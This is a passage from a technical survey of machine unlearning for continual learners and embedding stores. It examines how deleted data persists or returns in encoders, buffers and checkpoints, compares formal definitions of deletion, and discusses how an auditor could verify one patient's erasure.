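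Yong and colleagues take into account that retraining is itself random. They trained ten references from different random starts and compared encoders by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two encoders' embeddings of the same images, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|} .$$

The measure compares two encoders' tables of similarities between images, so it ignores rotations and equals 1 when the tables agree up to scale. On images of the deleted class, pairs of references scored between 0.78 and 0.84, and all seven unlearned encoders fell outside that range. SCRUB, which had passed the probe, scored 0.52 against the references, lower than the original encoder's 0.58. It had moved away from the original without moving towards a model trained without the class. An encoder can differ from the references in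 ways unrelated to the deleted images, so the lower score doesn't mean that SCRUB's encoder holds more about them.

### From whole classes to one person's records

All these experiments delete whole classes, whereas an erasure request concerns one person. After Alice's request, the clinic's encoder should still recognise her disease in other patients, so the clinic couldn't check the deletion by probing for the disease. A probe also needs an image as input, so it measures how well the encoder handles images of that kind, not whether anyone could extract Alice's scan from the weights.

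Jeon and colleagues also deleted images at random, 500 from each CIFAR-10 class, and adapted the index by replacing $Y$ with the true class of each deleted image. The retrained reference still classified 96% of the deleted images correctly. Its output probabilities diverged from the original model's by an average of 0.09, compared with 3.21 when a whole class was deleted. Unlearning therefore has much less to remove, and the index is harder to trust because it divides by the difference between the original and the reference. SalUn scored 0.86 on CIFAR-10 but −0.23 on CIFAR-100. Even this experiment removed a tenth of the training set, far more than one patient would contribute.

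Their membership inference attack, which used the network's activations on the deleted images to decide whether it had trained on them, also failed. It couldn't detect a trace of the images because its results were almost the same for the original network and one retrained without them. For a deleted CIFAR-10 class, it flagged 99.98% of the images as training data on the original network and 94.9% on the retrained one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 53.1% and 52.9%.

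The closest approach to an individual request comes from language models. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles, some of which the model has to forget. Here $Y$ records whether a question concerns a forgotten author. With $B$ for the original model's internal representation of the question and $U$ for the unlearned model's, they split the information in the original into two parts:

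$$I(Y;B)= I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}} .$$

Unlearning has removed the first part, which is present only in the original. The second part is also present in $U$, so it counts as residue. The researchers estimate this residue by training one simple classifier on each representation, requiring the two classifiers to agree, and measuring how well they predict $Y$.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. In a Llama-family model, simple gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forgotten profiles, left 0.41 bits. RMU, which alters internal representations, left 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the profiles had 0.002. The usual output test can rank methods in the opposite order. On a Gemma model, a method called NPO scored better than RMU on that test, 0.73 to 0.56, although NPO left three times as much residue.

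This is the clearest evidence of residue about particular people, although the people are invented, because the reference is so low. Any encoder represents aeroplanes and ships differently, but little besides training should distinguish a forgotten author from a retained one. A reference this close to zero is still a little surprising, since each question names its author and a probe could learn the names.

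The exact figures are also imprecise. The two parts should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same whichever unlearning method follows. For Llama, the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so some estimates must be wrong by a tenth of a bit or more. The models had also learned the profiles in a separate round of fine-tuning, which probably leaves stronger traces than training on one patient's note among many thousands.

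Goel and colleagues use the same classifiers as a stopgap. If both are confident that a question concerns a forgotten author, the system declines to answer. With RMU on Llama, this raised the output test score from 0.72 to 0.83. But the first classifier needs the original model's representation of every question, so the operator would have to keep running the model it was supposed to delete the data from.

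### Methods that change the features

Several methods change the embeddings directly. Jeon and colleagues' collapse-and-align method uses only the retained set. It first trains the encoder to pull retained images of the same class closer together and push different classes apart. The deleted images have no cluster of their own, so they drift into the clusters of other classes. The method then attaches a new final layer and trains the whole network on the retained set. On CIFAR-10, the index fell to 0.01, and test accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained reference. The procedure took five minutes, while retraining took more than two and a half hours.

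*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) independently tested collapse and align and reported much less favourable results. The index was 0.87 with 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes deleted, and 0.74 with ten CIFAR-100 classes deleted. The number of deleted classes can't fully explain the difference, because Jeon and colleagues had deleted 20 CIFAR-100 classes and reported 0.007. The networks and settings also differed, and the method may need careful tuning for each new task.

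Gao and colleagues block the shortcut through the final layer. They replace its weight vectors with the class averages,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1 & \cdots & \mu_K\end{pmatrix}^{\top},$$

so the model can stop recognising a class only if the embeddings change. This works well with UNSIR. On one CIFAR-10 class, the probe score fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, far below the reference's 77.4%, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%. With random labelling, it mostly revealed how much the method had relied on the shortcut. The model still recognised 80.7% of the deleted images at its output, and the probe score fell only from 92.5% to 85.7%. Gao and colleagues write that their variants consistently score below the reference, but in their own results only UNSIR does so in every setting.

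*Erase at the Core* applies pressure at four depths of the network instead of one. At each depth, Lee and colleagues attach a small auxiliary network and minimise two errors. One is the ordinary classification error on retained images, which protects accuracy. The other draws deleted images towards retained ones:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D_f||D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_f}\sum_{j\in D_r}\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\tau}=-\frac{\bar z_f\cdot\bar z_r}{\tau},$$

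where $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget set and the retained set, $z$ is an embedding scaled to length 1, $\tau$ is a constant, and the bars denote averages. The deeper layers count for more, since they carry most of the information about classes.

With 100 ImageNet classes deleted, this brought the index to within 0.05 of zero, while the next best method scored 0.40. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 76.5% to 73.8%, while the retrained reference reached 77.6%. On CIFAR-100 the index was 0.29. Adding the same supervision to the collapse-and-align method lowered its index only from 0.87 to 0.85.

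Lee and colleagues also count unlearning as successful when the embeddings of deleted classes differ strongly from the original encoder's. But *Erase at the Core* changes them far more than retraining does, with a CKA similarity to the original of 0.39, compared with 0.86 for the retrained reference. If an encoder handles one class far worse than an ordinary network would, an observer may even be able to tell what the operator deleted.

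All three approaches need images to train on, and all use the retained set. A clinic that kept only embeddings can't run them, because it has no images to feed into the encoder.

### What Bob's embedding says about Alice

Suppose the clinic does manage to repair its encoder. Its buffer still holds Bob's embedding $e_B=h_\theta(x_B)$, which it computed with the old weights $\theta$, and those depended on Alice's scan $x_A$. Her scan could affect his embedding only through the weights, so

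$$I(x_A;\,e_B \mid x_B)\;\le\; I(x_A;\,\theta \mid x_B).$$

Someone who already has Bob's scan can't learn more about Alice from his embedding than from the old encoder. The same holds for the whole buffer and everyone in it. An old checkpoint is therefore the richer source of information about Alice, and deleting it matters more than deleting Bob's vector.

Measurements by Yong and colleagues suggest that the influence is hard to detect. On images of the retained classes, pairs of retrained references had a CKA of 0.914 to 0.936. The original encoder, which had trained on 5,000 additional images of the deleted class, scored 0.916 against the same references. On this measure, those 5,000 images changed the other classes' embeddings no more than a different random start did. One patient's scan would normally have a much smaller effect. But CKA is a coarse summary, and none of these studies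 tried to attack other people's embeddings directly.

The random variation no longer hides Alice when someone can compare two versions. If the clinic adjusts its encoder in place and recomputes Bob's embedding, both versions start from the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the deletion. Anyone with a backup of the old buffer can then compare them, as with feature matrices. Small training sets are another exception. In the Wi-Fi sensor described earlier, the people recorded in the first stage, who may be few, shape every later embedding.

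A third exception arises when each person is a class of their own, as in a door-entry system trained to recognise twenty employees. After neural collapse, the weight vectors of all the classes add up to zero. Deleting Alice's vector and leaving the rest alone is then useless, because hers is minus the sum of the others. In the three-class example,

$$-(w_1+w_2)=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)=\mu_3 .$$

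In any network, if the old average of all the prototypes survives, anyone can multiply it by the number of people and subtract the remaining prototypes to obtain Alice's. Real networks reach the collapsed arrangement only approximately, so their weights would give only an estimate of Alice's prototype. The arrangement is also impossible when the number of classes exceeds the length of the embedding by more than one, which rules it out for an encoder trained on many thousands of people.

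### Why the clinic cannot simply recompute them

Computing Bob's new embedding, $h_{\text{new}}(x_B)$, requires his scan, and his old embedding can't replace it. Suppose the old encoder distinguished blood cells only by size, and the new one also uses colour. Two cells of the same size but different colours then have the same old embedding but need different new ones, and no conversion can recover the colour from the old embedding.

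The clinic can still convert the old embeddings approximately by running new or public images through both encoders and fitting a linear map from the old embeddings to the new ones, as ALGEN does for text. But as with any conversion of stored embeddings, the result may still carry Alice's influence.

Recomputing the buffer might not bring it closer to the retrained reference anyway. Yong and colleagues measured how well each encoder's embeddings of retained images matched those of the references. The original encoder scored 0.916, and all seven unlearned encoders scored lower, although POUR-P came within 0.001. SSD and SCRUB moved the average embedding of retained images at more than 100 degrees to the direction retraining would have moved it. So for the people who stay in the buffer, the old embeddings were at least as close to what retraining would have produced as the unlearned encoders'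 embeddings were.

Stored activations from an earlier layer could replace the missing scans. Jeon and colleagues tested a method that freezes the early layers, resets the last ten and retrains them on the retained set. Because the frozen layers never change, activations saved from the last of them could be used instead of the images, though they would not reproduce the random crops and flips that the researchers applied during training. On CIFAR-10 the method removed more information about the deleted class than full retraining did, with an index of −0.35, and test accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.6%. On ImageNet the index was −0.05, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 65.8%.

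The early layers would still retain whatever they had learned from Alice. That may matter little, since Yong and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both found that the early layers of original and retrained networks differ only slightly. The larger risk is to everyone else in the buffer. If a clinic stores early activations so that it can remove Alice from its encoder, it makes Bob's scan easier to reconstruct.

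## Whether later training brings deleted data back

After the clinic deletes Alice's records and adjusts its encoder, it continues training the model on new scans. This training can undo the deletion by replaying an entry of hers that the operator missed or by strengthening features that unlearning left in the encoder.

### Replaying what the operator missed

In the three-class example, deleting the third class left an embedding equal to $\mu_3$ with a score of −1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. If one such embedding is still in the replay buffer with its label, a single training step on it, with the usual classification error and a step size of 1, raises the score for its own class to −0.23 and lowers the others to −0.88. The model predicts the third class again, although the encoder hasn't changed. Real step sizes are much smaller, but replay repeats the step many times.

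Adhikari and colleagues observed this kind of recovery with raw images, for a task they meant to keep. Deleting another task reduced the model's accuracy on the retained task, and the next round of training partly restored it because the buffer still held that task's images. Leftover embeddings of a deleted task would presumably have a similar effect, but only on the layers that take them as input.

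Other people's rows can also carry Alice's influence. The buffer in these experiments keeps the scores that an earlier model gave each image, and later training pulls the model back towards those scores. If the operator deletes only Alice's rows, Bob's row may still hold scores from a model that had trained on her scan. The operator can fix this by recomputing the scores with the unlearned model.

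### Strengthening what unlearning left behind

Data can also return when the buffer is clean. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* analyses the simplest case, in which the encoder $h$ stays fixed and the final layer takes one training step on a new record $x'$. The model's scores for any other record $x$ then change by

$$-\eta\,\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,g ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ describes how the error on $x'$ depends on its scores. The more similar the two embeddings are, the more the new record changes the answer for the old one. If the encoder still places Alice's scan near those of new patients with her disease, training on them also changes its answer for her.

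Adhikari and colleagues split Tiny-ImageNet into 20 tasks of ten classes each and ran a random sequence of learning and deletion requests with six existing unlearning methods. When they deleted a task, they also removed its images from the buffer. As the model learned further tasks, its accuracy on the one deleted task they tracked rose again with every method except SCRUB, which had already ruined the model. They attribute the rise to new tasks that resembled the deleted one. Unlike a linear probe, this test uses no labels for the deleted task, so a network that had never learned it should stay near the 10% expected from guessing.

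At the end of the sequence, average accuracy on deleted tasks was 36.0% with SalUn and 15.7% with Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a random network on the deleted data. Relapse can account for at most 7.2 points of SalUn's figure, because that was the average change in accuracy since deletion. SalUn's average accuracy was therefore at least 28.8% immediately after deletion.

The relapse score also counts falls in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher's relapse score was 23.6 points, but its accuracy on deleted tasks ended at 14.6%, so at least nine points of that change must have been a further fall.

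### Deleting a task by turning its weights into noise

The method that Adhikari and colleagues propose, UnCLe, uses one network to generate the weights of another. This generator, $H$, has its own weights $\phi$. It receives a short code $c_t$ for each task, 32 learned numbers, and produces a classifier for that task. To delete task $f$, UnCLe retrains the generator so that the task's code produces noise:

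$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|H(c_f;\phi)-z_i\big\|^2+L_{\text{keep}} .$$

Here, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are random vectors, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the deletion, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises any change to the classifiers for other tasks. The procedure needs no training data.

On all four datasets, accuracy on the deleted tasks ended at 10.0%, the level of random guessing. Deletion also freed capacity for new tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, average accuracy on the retained tasks was 55.2%, compared with 50.5% when the same system learned without deleting.

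However, $L_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the other classifiers as they were before the deletion. If a later task benefited from what the generator had learned from the deleted task, that influence remains, and accuracy on the deleted task doesn't reveal it.

### Models that match the reference only at first

The update formula has an awkward consequence for anyone who checks unlearning by comparing answers. Suppose the unlearned model and the retrained reference give identical scores on $N$ records, and let the rows of $\Phi_u$ and $\Phi_r$ be their embeddings of those records. Now train both final layers for one step on the same record, measure how far their scores drift apart, and repeat from the start for each record. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* proves that the squared differences, after dividing out the step size and the size of the gradient, add up to

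$$\big\|\Phi_r\Phi_r^{\top}-\Phi_u\Phi_u^{\top}\big\|^2 .$$

The two models keep agreeing after every such step only if the dot product of every pair of embeddings is the same in both models. Comparing their answers can't establish this.

The study then used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from a small image network. It froze each resulting encoder and trained a new final layer on the retained images plus half of the deleted ones. In general, the further an encoder's features were from those of the reference, the more its accuracy on the deleted images differed from the reference's. That accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so poor unlearning didn't always make the deleted images easier to relearn. Because the test trains on half of the deleted images, it is harsher than ordinary training on new data.

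In another test, the researchers trained new final layers to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained reference encoder and 89.7% with the original, but only 80.4% with SalUn's encoder and 75.5% with random labelling's. These two methods had damaged features that a continual learner would need later. Adding the missing reference features to SalUn's encoder recovered most of the lost accuracy. An operator can't repair an encoder this way, because it requires the retrained reference.

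Erasing features is sometimes not enough to match a model retrained without the deleted data. The study constructs a dataset in which one simple feature predicts every label, so the original model learns nothing else. Removing an arbitrarily small part of the data makes a second, more complicated feature informative, and a retrained model relies on that feature instead. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to learn the second feature, which the original model did not learn.

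### One deletion after another

Forgotten data can also return when the model learns nothing new and only processes more deletion requests. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) deleted data in three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. One of their networks recognised 100 people, and each round removed three of them. The model unlearned with SalUn identified 0.7% of test photos of the first three people after the first round and 37.8% after the second. Park and colleagues explain that later deletions move the boundaries between classes, so the model may again recognise people deleted earlier.

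Their own method, SAFER, trains the network to keep the embeddings of each retained class close together. For every deleted image, it also trains the network to give the true class no probability and to spread the probability at random over the retained classes. This makes the margin

$$\ell_y-\max_{k\neq y}\ell_k$$

negative, where $\ell_y$ is the score of the true class and the $\ell_k$ are the other scores. A clearly negative margin leaves room for later changes. In the face test, accuracy on people deleted in earlier rounds stayed at zero.

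Park and colleagues also tested a case closer to an ordinary erasure request. A network sorted photos of 1,216 people into eight age groups, and each round deleted 20 people's data. Because the age groups remained, the target is the reference's accuracy, not zero. The table shows the percentage of deleted people's training photos that each model placed in the right age group.

| Model | First 20 people, after round 1 | The same people, after round 2 | People from rounds 1 and 2, after round 3 |
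|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 73.7 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| SalUn | 21.3 | 27.8 | 52.3 |
| SCRUB | 76.5 | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| SAFER | 71.9 | 76.0 | 78.7 |

SAFER started close to the reference and finished 12 points above it. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only three runs and the reference's results had a spread of five to seven points. SalUn's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 52.3%, which brought the model closer to the reference, though the rise would look like a failure if the goal were low accuracy.

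A model's ability to forget can also decline over a long sequence of deletion requests. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five unlearning methods on Tiny-ImageNet, with no new learning between requests. When each request covered a random 1% of the training images, the model's accuracy on the last batch deleted was about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request. When each request covered a whole class, SalUn and random labelling continued to delete new classes fairly well, but the model began to recognise earlier ones again. With SalUn, it regained most of the classes deleted in requests 35 to 60.

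Shi and colleagues explain this with a linear model that unlearns by raising its squared error on the deleted records. Each request changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_t=(I+M_t)\,\theta_{t-1}-b_t ,$$

where $M_t$ is a multiple of the deleted records' feature matrix and $b_t$ depends on their labels. If all requests involve the same direction in the space of weights, each one stretches the weights in that direction by a factor of at least $1+\rho$. With $\rho=0.05$, 60 requests stretch them almost 19-fold. To stop the weights from growing without limit, training must either avoid that direction, which weakens new deletions, or push back along it, which undoes old ones.

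The proof of this growth covers linear models and networks that behave almost linearly. The argument that the growth leads to the two failures is plausible and supported by the experiments, but not proven. As requests accumulated, the weight changes became smaller where forgetting got worse.

The results for random images are harder to judge because Shi and colleagues treat lower accuracy on deleted images as better, while the age-group test shows that rising accuracy can bring a model closer to the reference. The whole-class results don't have this problem, since the reference never predicts a deleted class. Exact subtraction from stored sums, as in Analytic Continual Unlearning, avoids the build-up because the result depends only on which records remain.

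### Continual learners designed for deletion

The safest arrangement, proposed by Liu, Liu and Stone in 2022, is to give each removable task its own network and discard that network on request. Nothing learned from one task reaches another, so later training can't bring a deleted task back. However, memory use grows with every task, and no task can benefit from training on another. Adhikari and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, where separate networks averaged 63.1% on retained tasks and UnCLe 62.7%. But on five datasets of digits, letters and clothing, separate networks reached 85.0% and UnCLe 94.1%.

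Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, fit all the tasks into one network. Each task uses a small share of the connections, for example 10% in every layer. It can borrow connections that an earlier task trained, but it can't change them. If $M$ has a 1 for every connection already in use and a 0 for every free one, training follows

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\odot(1-M),$$

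where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To delete a task, the system resets all the weights that it trained. If later tasks had borrowed some of them, the system retrains those weights on stored examples from the later tasks.

Özdenizci and colleagues describe this deletion as exact, which is clearly true if no later task reused the deleted task's weights. But if a later task did reuse them, its training selected connections and adjusted its own weights to work with the reused ones. Resetting the deleted task's weights leaves those connections and adjustments in place, so it is hard to see how the result could exactly match a model never trained on the deleted task.

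*Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) sorts individual weights by their role. For each weight, it measures how strongly the error reacts to a small change, first on records to keep and then on records to delete. Weights that matter only for retained records stay frozen during the deletion. The method resets those that matter only for deleted records, and leaves those that matter for neither free for new tasks. Weights that matter for both move in a direction that raises the error on deleted records, after the method has removed the part of that movement that would affect retained ones:

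$$g_{\perp}=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

Here, $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the error on deleted and retained records. For instance, if $g_f=(1,1)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$, the weights move along $(0,1)$. Only 0.06% of the weights were used only for deleted data, so resetting them has very little effect. Nearly all the unlearning comes from changing weights that deleted and retained data share.

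To repair any damage from the edit, the method trains the edited network to match its pre-edit outputs on a sample of retained records. It blocks the outputs for deleted classes, but the paper acknowledges that the earlier model's relative scores for the remaining classes still reflect its training on the deleted data. When a request covers single records, there is no deleted class to block.

The results depend on what the operator deletes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on a deleted class fell to zero, as it should. Accuracy on a deleted subclass, such as one kind of tree, was still 50.0% with one network, against 23.3% for the reference, and 74.3% with another, against 24.0%. A subclass relies on almost the same weights as the class that contains it, which leaves few to reset.

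For single images, the two measures of success disagree. With the larger network, the unlearned model still classified 97.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 69.6% for the reference. Yet a membership audit, which tried to tell the two models apart by their confidence on each image, scored 51.6, where 50 is guessing. *Learning with Unlearning* concludes that accuracy is a poor guide to forgetting. But the accuracy figures themselves allow a simpler test, which guesses that an answer came from the unlearned model whenever it is correct. On the audit's scale, this would score

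$$100\times\frac{1+0.978-0.696}{2}\approx 64 .$$

The audit therefore missed a difference that a cruder test can find.

The study also used recordings of 20 people operating a robot by remote control. In the audit of this dataset, every unlearning method, including the study's own, scored at least 20 points away from guessing. The researchers suggest that each person's movements were nearly unique, so no similar records remained to hide the deleted ones. Real erasure requests may often be closer to this case than to CIFAR-100.

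The designs also differ in what they keep, and in whether repairing the model requires anyone's records.

| Design | What it stores | Smallest unit it can delete | Personal data in the repair store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | One network per task | Task | None, as no repair is needed |
| UnCLe | The generator and one code per task | Task | No records, but a code could describe one person if the task does |
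| Özdenizci and colleagues | One network, a map of each task's connections and raw examples | Task | Yes, if the examples come from people |
| *Learning with Unlearning* | One network and a frozen copy of its previous state | Single record | The old copy carries the deleted data's influence, and repair also needs a sample of retained records |

The method in *Learning with Unlearning* stores no past examples while it learns, but whoever requests a deletion must supply both the records to delete and the retained sample, so a clinic that has discarded its scans cannot use it. Deleting a task helps Alice only if the operator put her data in a separate task. If the task covers a whole hospital, the clinic would have to delete every patient's data from that hospital to remove hers.

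### The trade-off between forgetting and retention

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse the conflict between preserving old knowledge and deleting part of it, for a learner that fits each new dataset while staying close to its previous weights:

$$w_t=\arg\min_w\; L_t(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

Here, $L_t$ is the average error on dataset $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how firmly the learner holds on to the past. Suppose there is only one weight and the error is a parabola with curvature $\mu$ and its lowest point at $\hat w_t$. The solution is then

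$$w_t=(1-\rho)\,\hat w_t+\rho\,w_{t-1},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

Each new dataset multiplies the influence of all earlier data by $\rho$. If $\mu=\lambda=1$, ten further datasets reduce the influence of Alice's data to less than a thousandth of what it was. If $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=9$, about 35% remains. Bob's data fades at the same rate if it arrived at the same time as Alice's.

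Hu and colleagues measure how much worse the published model does on the retained datasets than the best possible model. They split this shortfall into two parts. One is the error that remains even after perfect retraining, because a continual learner forgets. The other is the error that unlearning adds. For $N$ retained datasets, they prove that the first part is at most

$$L\left(2r\kappa\,\frac{(N-1)(1-\rho^N)}{N(1-\rho)}+r\rho^N\right)+\Gamma .$$

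Here $L$ limits how steeply the error can change, $r$ is how far the weights may move from their starting point, and $\kappa$ depends on the curvature and $\lambda$. The last term, $\Gamma$, shrinks as each dataset grows, but the others don't, because no single model fits all the datasets perfectly. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises the error from forgetting can differ greatly from the one that minimises the error from unlearning, so the operator has to compromise. The bound is an upper limit for one type of learner, so it doesn't prove that every learner faces the same conflict.

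The theorem assumes that the weights stay within distance $r$ of their starting point throughout, that each dataset has a best fit within that region, and that the curvature there lies between two finite limits, the lower of which is $\mu$. It allows $\mu$ to be negative, as it can be for neural networks, if $\lambda$ is greater than $-\mu$. But when $\mu$ is negative, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the bound grows with each dataset, so the theorem no longer guarantees that old influence fades.

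To certify a deletion, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the model before publishing it. The published model must be almost indistinguishable, in the sense of differential privacy, from a retrained model with the same kind of noise. Their simplest method lets the deleted data's influence fade naturally and adds enough noise to hide what remains. It needs almost no extra storage but can badly reduce accuracy when the deleted data is recent. A second method corrects the weights using second derivatives of the error, which allows less noise but requires more storage. For a least-squares classifier, those second derivatives form the feature matrix, so storing them can carry the same privacy risks as storing that matrix.

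The certificate applies to whole datasets, although Hu and colleagues write that the method extends to single records. It covers each published model separately, but not comparisons between versions or the internal model, which the operator continues to train without noise. The simplest method doesn't remove Alice's influence from the internal model, so the clinic still holds it until later training happens to wear it away.

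## How deletion can be verified

Suppose the clinic tells Alice that it has deleted her data. To check this, an auditor first has to decide whether the statement covers only the model the clinic uses or publishes, or everything the clinic keeps, including buffers, matrices, logs and old checkpoints.

### The published model and the stored state

Most definitions of unlearning compare the model with the retrained reference and ignore the rest of the system. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, separate the two standards. In their set-up, the operator holds an internal model and adds random noise to it before releasing it, a step written here as $P$. After the $i$-th request $u_i$, the released model must satisfy

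$$P\big(\mathcal{U}(D_{i-1},u_i,\theta_{i-1})\big)\;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\;P\big(\mathcal{A}(D_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ is the previous internal model and $D_i$ is the data that remains. The sign $\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ means that the two sides are almost indistinguishable, in the sense of differential privacy. The internal model may still carry traces of deleted records, so Neel and colleagues call it a "secret state".

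They call unlearning perfect if the guarantee covers everything the algorithm saves. To meet this standard, the operator saves only the noisy released model and starts the next update from it. For smooth, strongly bowl-shaped error functions, such as that of a regularised least-squares classifier, meeting the stricter standard reduces accuracy only slightly and adds little computing time. For flatter error functions, their techniques do not seem to meet it, and none of their results covers a neural-network encoder.

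Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define deletion for the whole system. They compare a real world, in which Alice hands over her data and later has it deleted, with an ideal world in which she never contacts the operator. The state is what the operator's memory contains at the end, and the view is everything that other people have observed. For any procedure $T$ that tries to tell the worlds apart by answering 1 or 0, the difference

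$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{state}_{\text{real}},\text{view}_{\text{real}})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{state}_{\text{ideal}},\text{view}_{\text{ideal}})=1]\big|$$

must be negligible.

The state includes the memory layout. If the operator stores files one after another, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal the file's size and perhaps its owner. Garg and colleagues therefore suggest history-independent data structures, whose layout does not reveal the order of past changes. A repaired graph index generally lacks this property, because its links can differ from those of an index built without Alice's vector.

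The condition on what other people observe rules out publishing even an exact sum, as Cohen and colleagues point out, because Alice's data changed a total that others saw. A clinic that publishes its least-squares classifier would fail this condition however carefully it deletes data. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) proposes a version of deletion-compliance without this privacy condition, and history-independent data structures satisfy that version.

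Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, also judge everything the system stores, but relax the comparison with retraining. Let $I(S,U)$ be the contents of the system after it has learned from the dataset $S$ and deleted the records $U$. For every $S$ there must be a subset $S'$, chosen without knowing who will ask for deletion, such that for every $U$

$$I(S,U)\;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\;I(S'\setminus U,\varnothing).$$

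For example, a system might pick 1,000 records at random, train on those and discard the rest. If Alice's record is among the 1,000 and she asks for its deletion, the system deletes it and retrains on the other 999. This procedure fails the usual definition, because a fresh start without Alice's record would have picked 1,000 records again. It passes the system-aware definition, with the original 1,000 records as $S'$. The records the system discarded at the start need no further deletion.

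Lu and colleagues apply this to a linear classifier that stores a record only if it has stored few similar ones before. To delete a stored record, the system removes it and subtracts its contribution from a matrix and a label sum, much as Analytic Continual Unlearning does. The system's memory use grows more slowly than the dataset.

They also argue that the stored records reveal no more about a deleted person than the full retained set would. This isn't true in general, because the choice of which records to store can depend on the deleted one. In the earlier example, a system stores only the largest number it has received. If Bob contributes 3 and Alice contributes 9, the system stores 9, and after Alice's deletion it stores nothing. This satisfies the definition. But if Bob finds the store empty, he can infer that the deleted number was larger than his, which he could not have inferred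 from the retained set {3}.

### One embedding left on disk

Suppose the clinic never trained its encoder on Alice's data, and it subtracts her record exactly from its matrix and classifier. Its model then equals the retrained reference, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. But the clinic had saved her embedding when the scan arrived so it could do the subtraction later, and it forgets to delete that file.

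The clinic meets any definition that covers only the model. As Lu and colleagues note, the traditional definition places no such requirement on auxiliary information stored outside the model. The clinic fails the definition of Garg and colleagues. Let $T$ output 1 if the disk contains Alice's embedding and 0 otherwise. $T$ outputs 1 in the real world and 0 in the ideal one, so the difference is 1, the largest possible value. An auditor could not find the file by testing the model's answers, because the file does not affect them.

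### Searching raw storage

The direct way to find such a file is to recompute Alice's embedding and search the disk for it. The auditor needs Alice's record, the encoder version that produced the stored vector, and read access to the files. The ChromaDB test by Chakraborttii and colleagues showed that access through the database's normal interface is not enough.

The auditor compares the new embedding with every stored vector and examines any with a similarity close to 1. Approximate search would be faster but could miss the entry. Checking a million vectors of 768 numbers each takes 768 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

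An auditor may be able to search a database file for Alice's embedding without knowing the file format, if the database stores the entries of each vector next to one another, without compression or encryption. If each vector has 768 four-byte entries, a file with a million vectors takes up about 3 gigabytes and has 768 million positions where a vector could start. Comparing Alice's embedding with the 768 numbers that follow each position takes about 590 billion multiplications, which is feasible on one computer.

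A search that finds nothing is evidence of deletion only if it would have found the vector had it been there. The auditor can check this by first searching for a record that the clinic still holds. If that search fails, the auditor has the wrong encoder, the wrong files or a format that the search can't handle.

False matches are also possible. Two notes with the same standard wording have the same embedding even if they describe different patients, so a match for a short note may belong to another patient.

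An operator can hide a vector from this search by transforming it. For example, the search would miss a rotated copy, which still preserves everything in the original embedding. When Chakraborttii and colleagues multiplied 500 deleted vectors by a secret rotation matrix, the text attack's ROUGE-L score fell to 0.073, the level of pure noise. After they reversed the rotation, it rose to 0.215, about the same as for the untouched vectors. The search also misses encrypted copies, vectors converted for a newer encoder, and sums that include the record. To find compressed vectors, it needs a looser threshold or a comparison in compressed form.

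Keeping the old encoder for the search creates a privacy risk, because the encoder may carry the influence of Alice's scan. The clinic should not keep it just for an audit. Alice or the auditor can instead obtain her embedding before the deletion and hold it until the search is complete, so the clinic can delete the old encoder without waiting for the search.

Someone who can only send queries has much weaker evidence. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that the average query took 34.8 microseconds after soft deletion and 33.3 after true deletion, a fall of 4.3%. They suggest that response times could reveal which kind of deletion had happened. But the number of distance calculations fell by only 0.4%, from 672.7 to 669.9, so skipping deleted nodes explains little of the time saved. Ordinary network delays would also hide a difference of 1.5 microseconds in a single query.

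### Membership inference for one record

Membership inference looks for a record's influence on the model rather than for the record itself. The simplest tests apply the same rule to every record, such as treating high confidence in the right answer as a sign that the record was in the training data. But some records are easy to classify even for a model that wasn't trained on them, and others remain hard after training.

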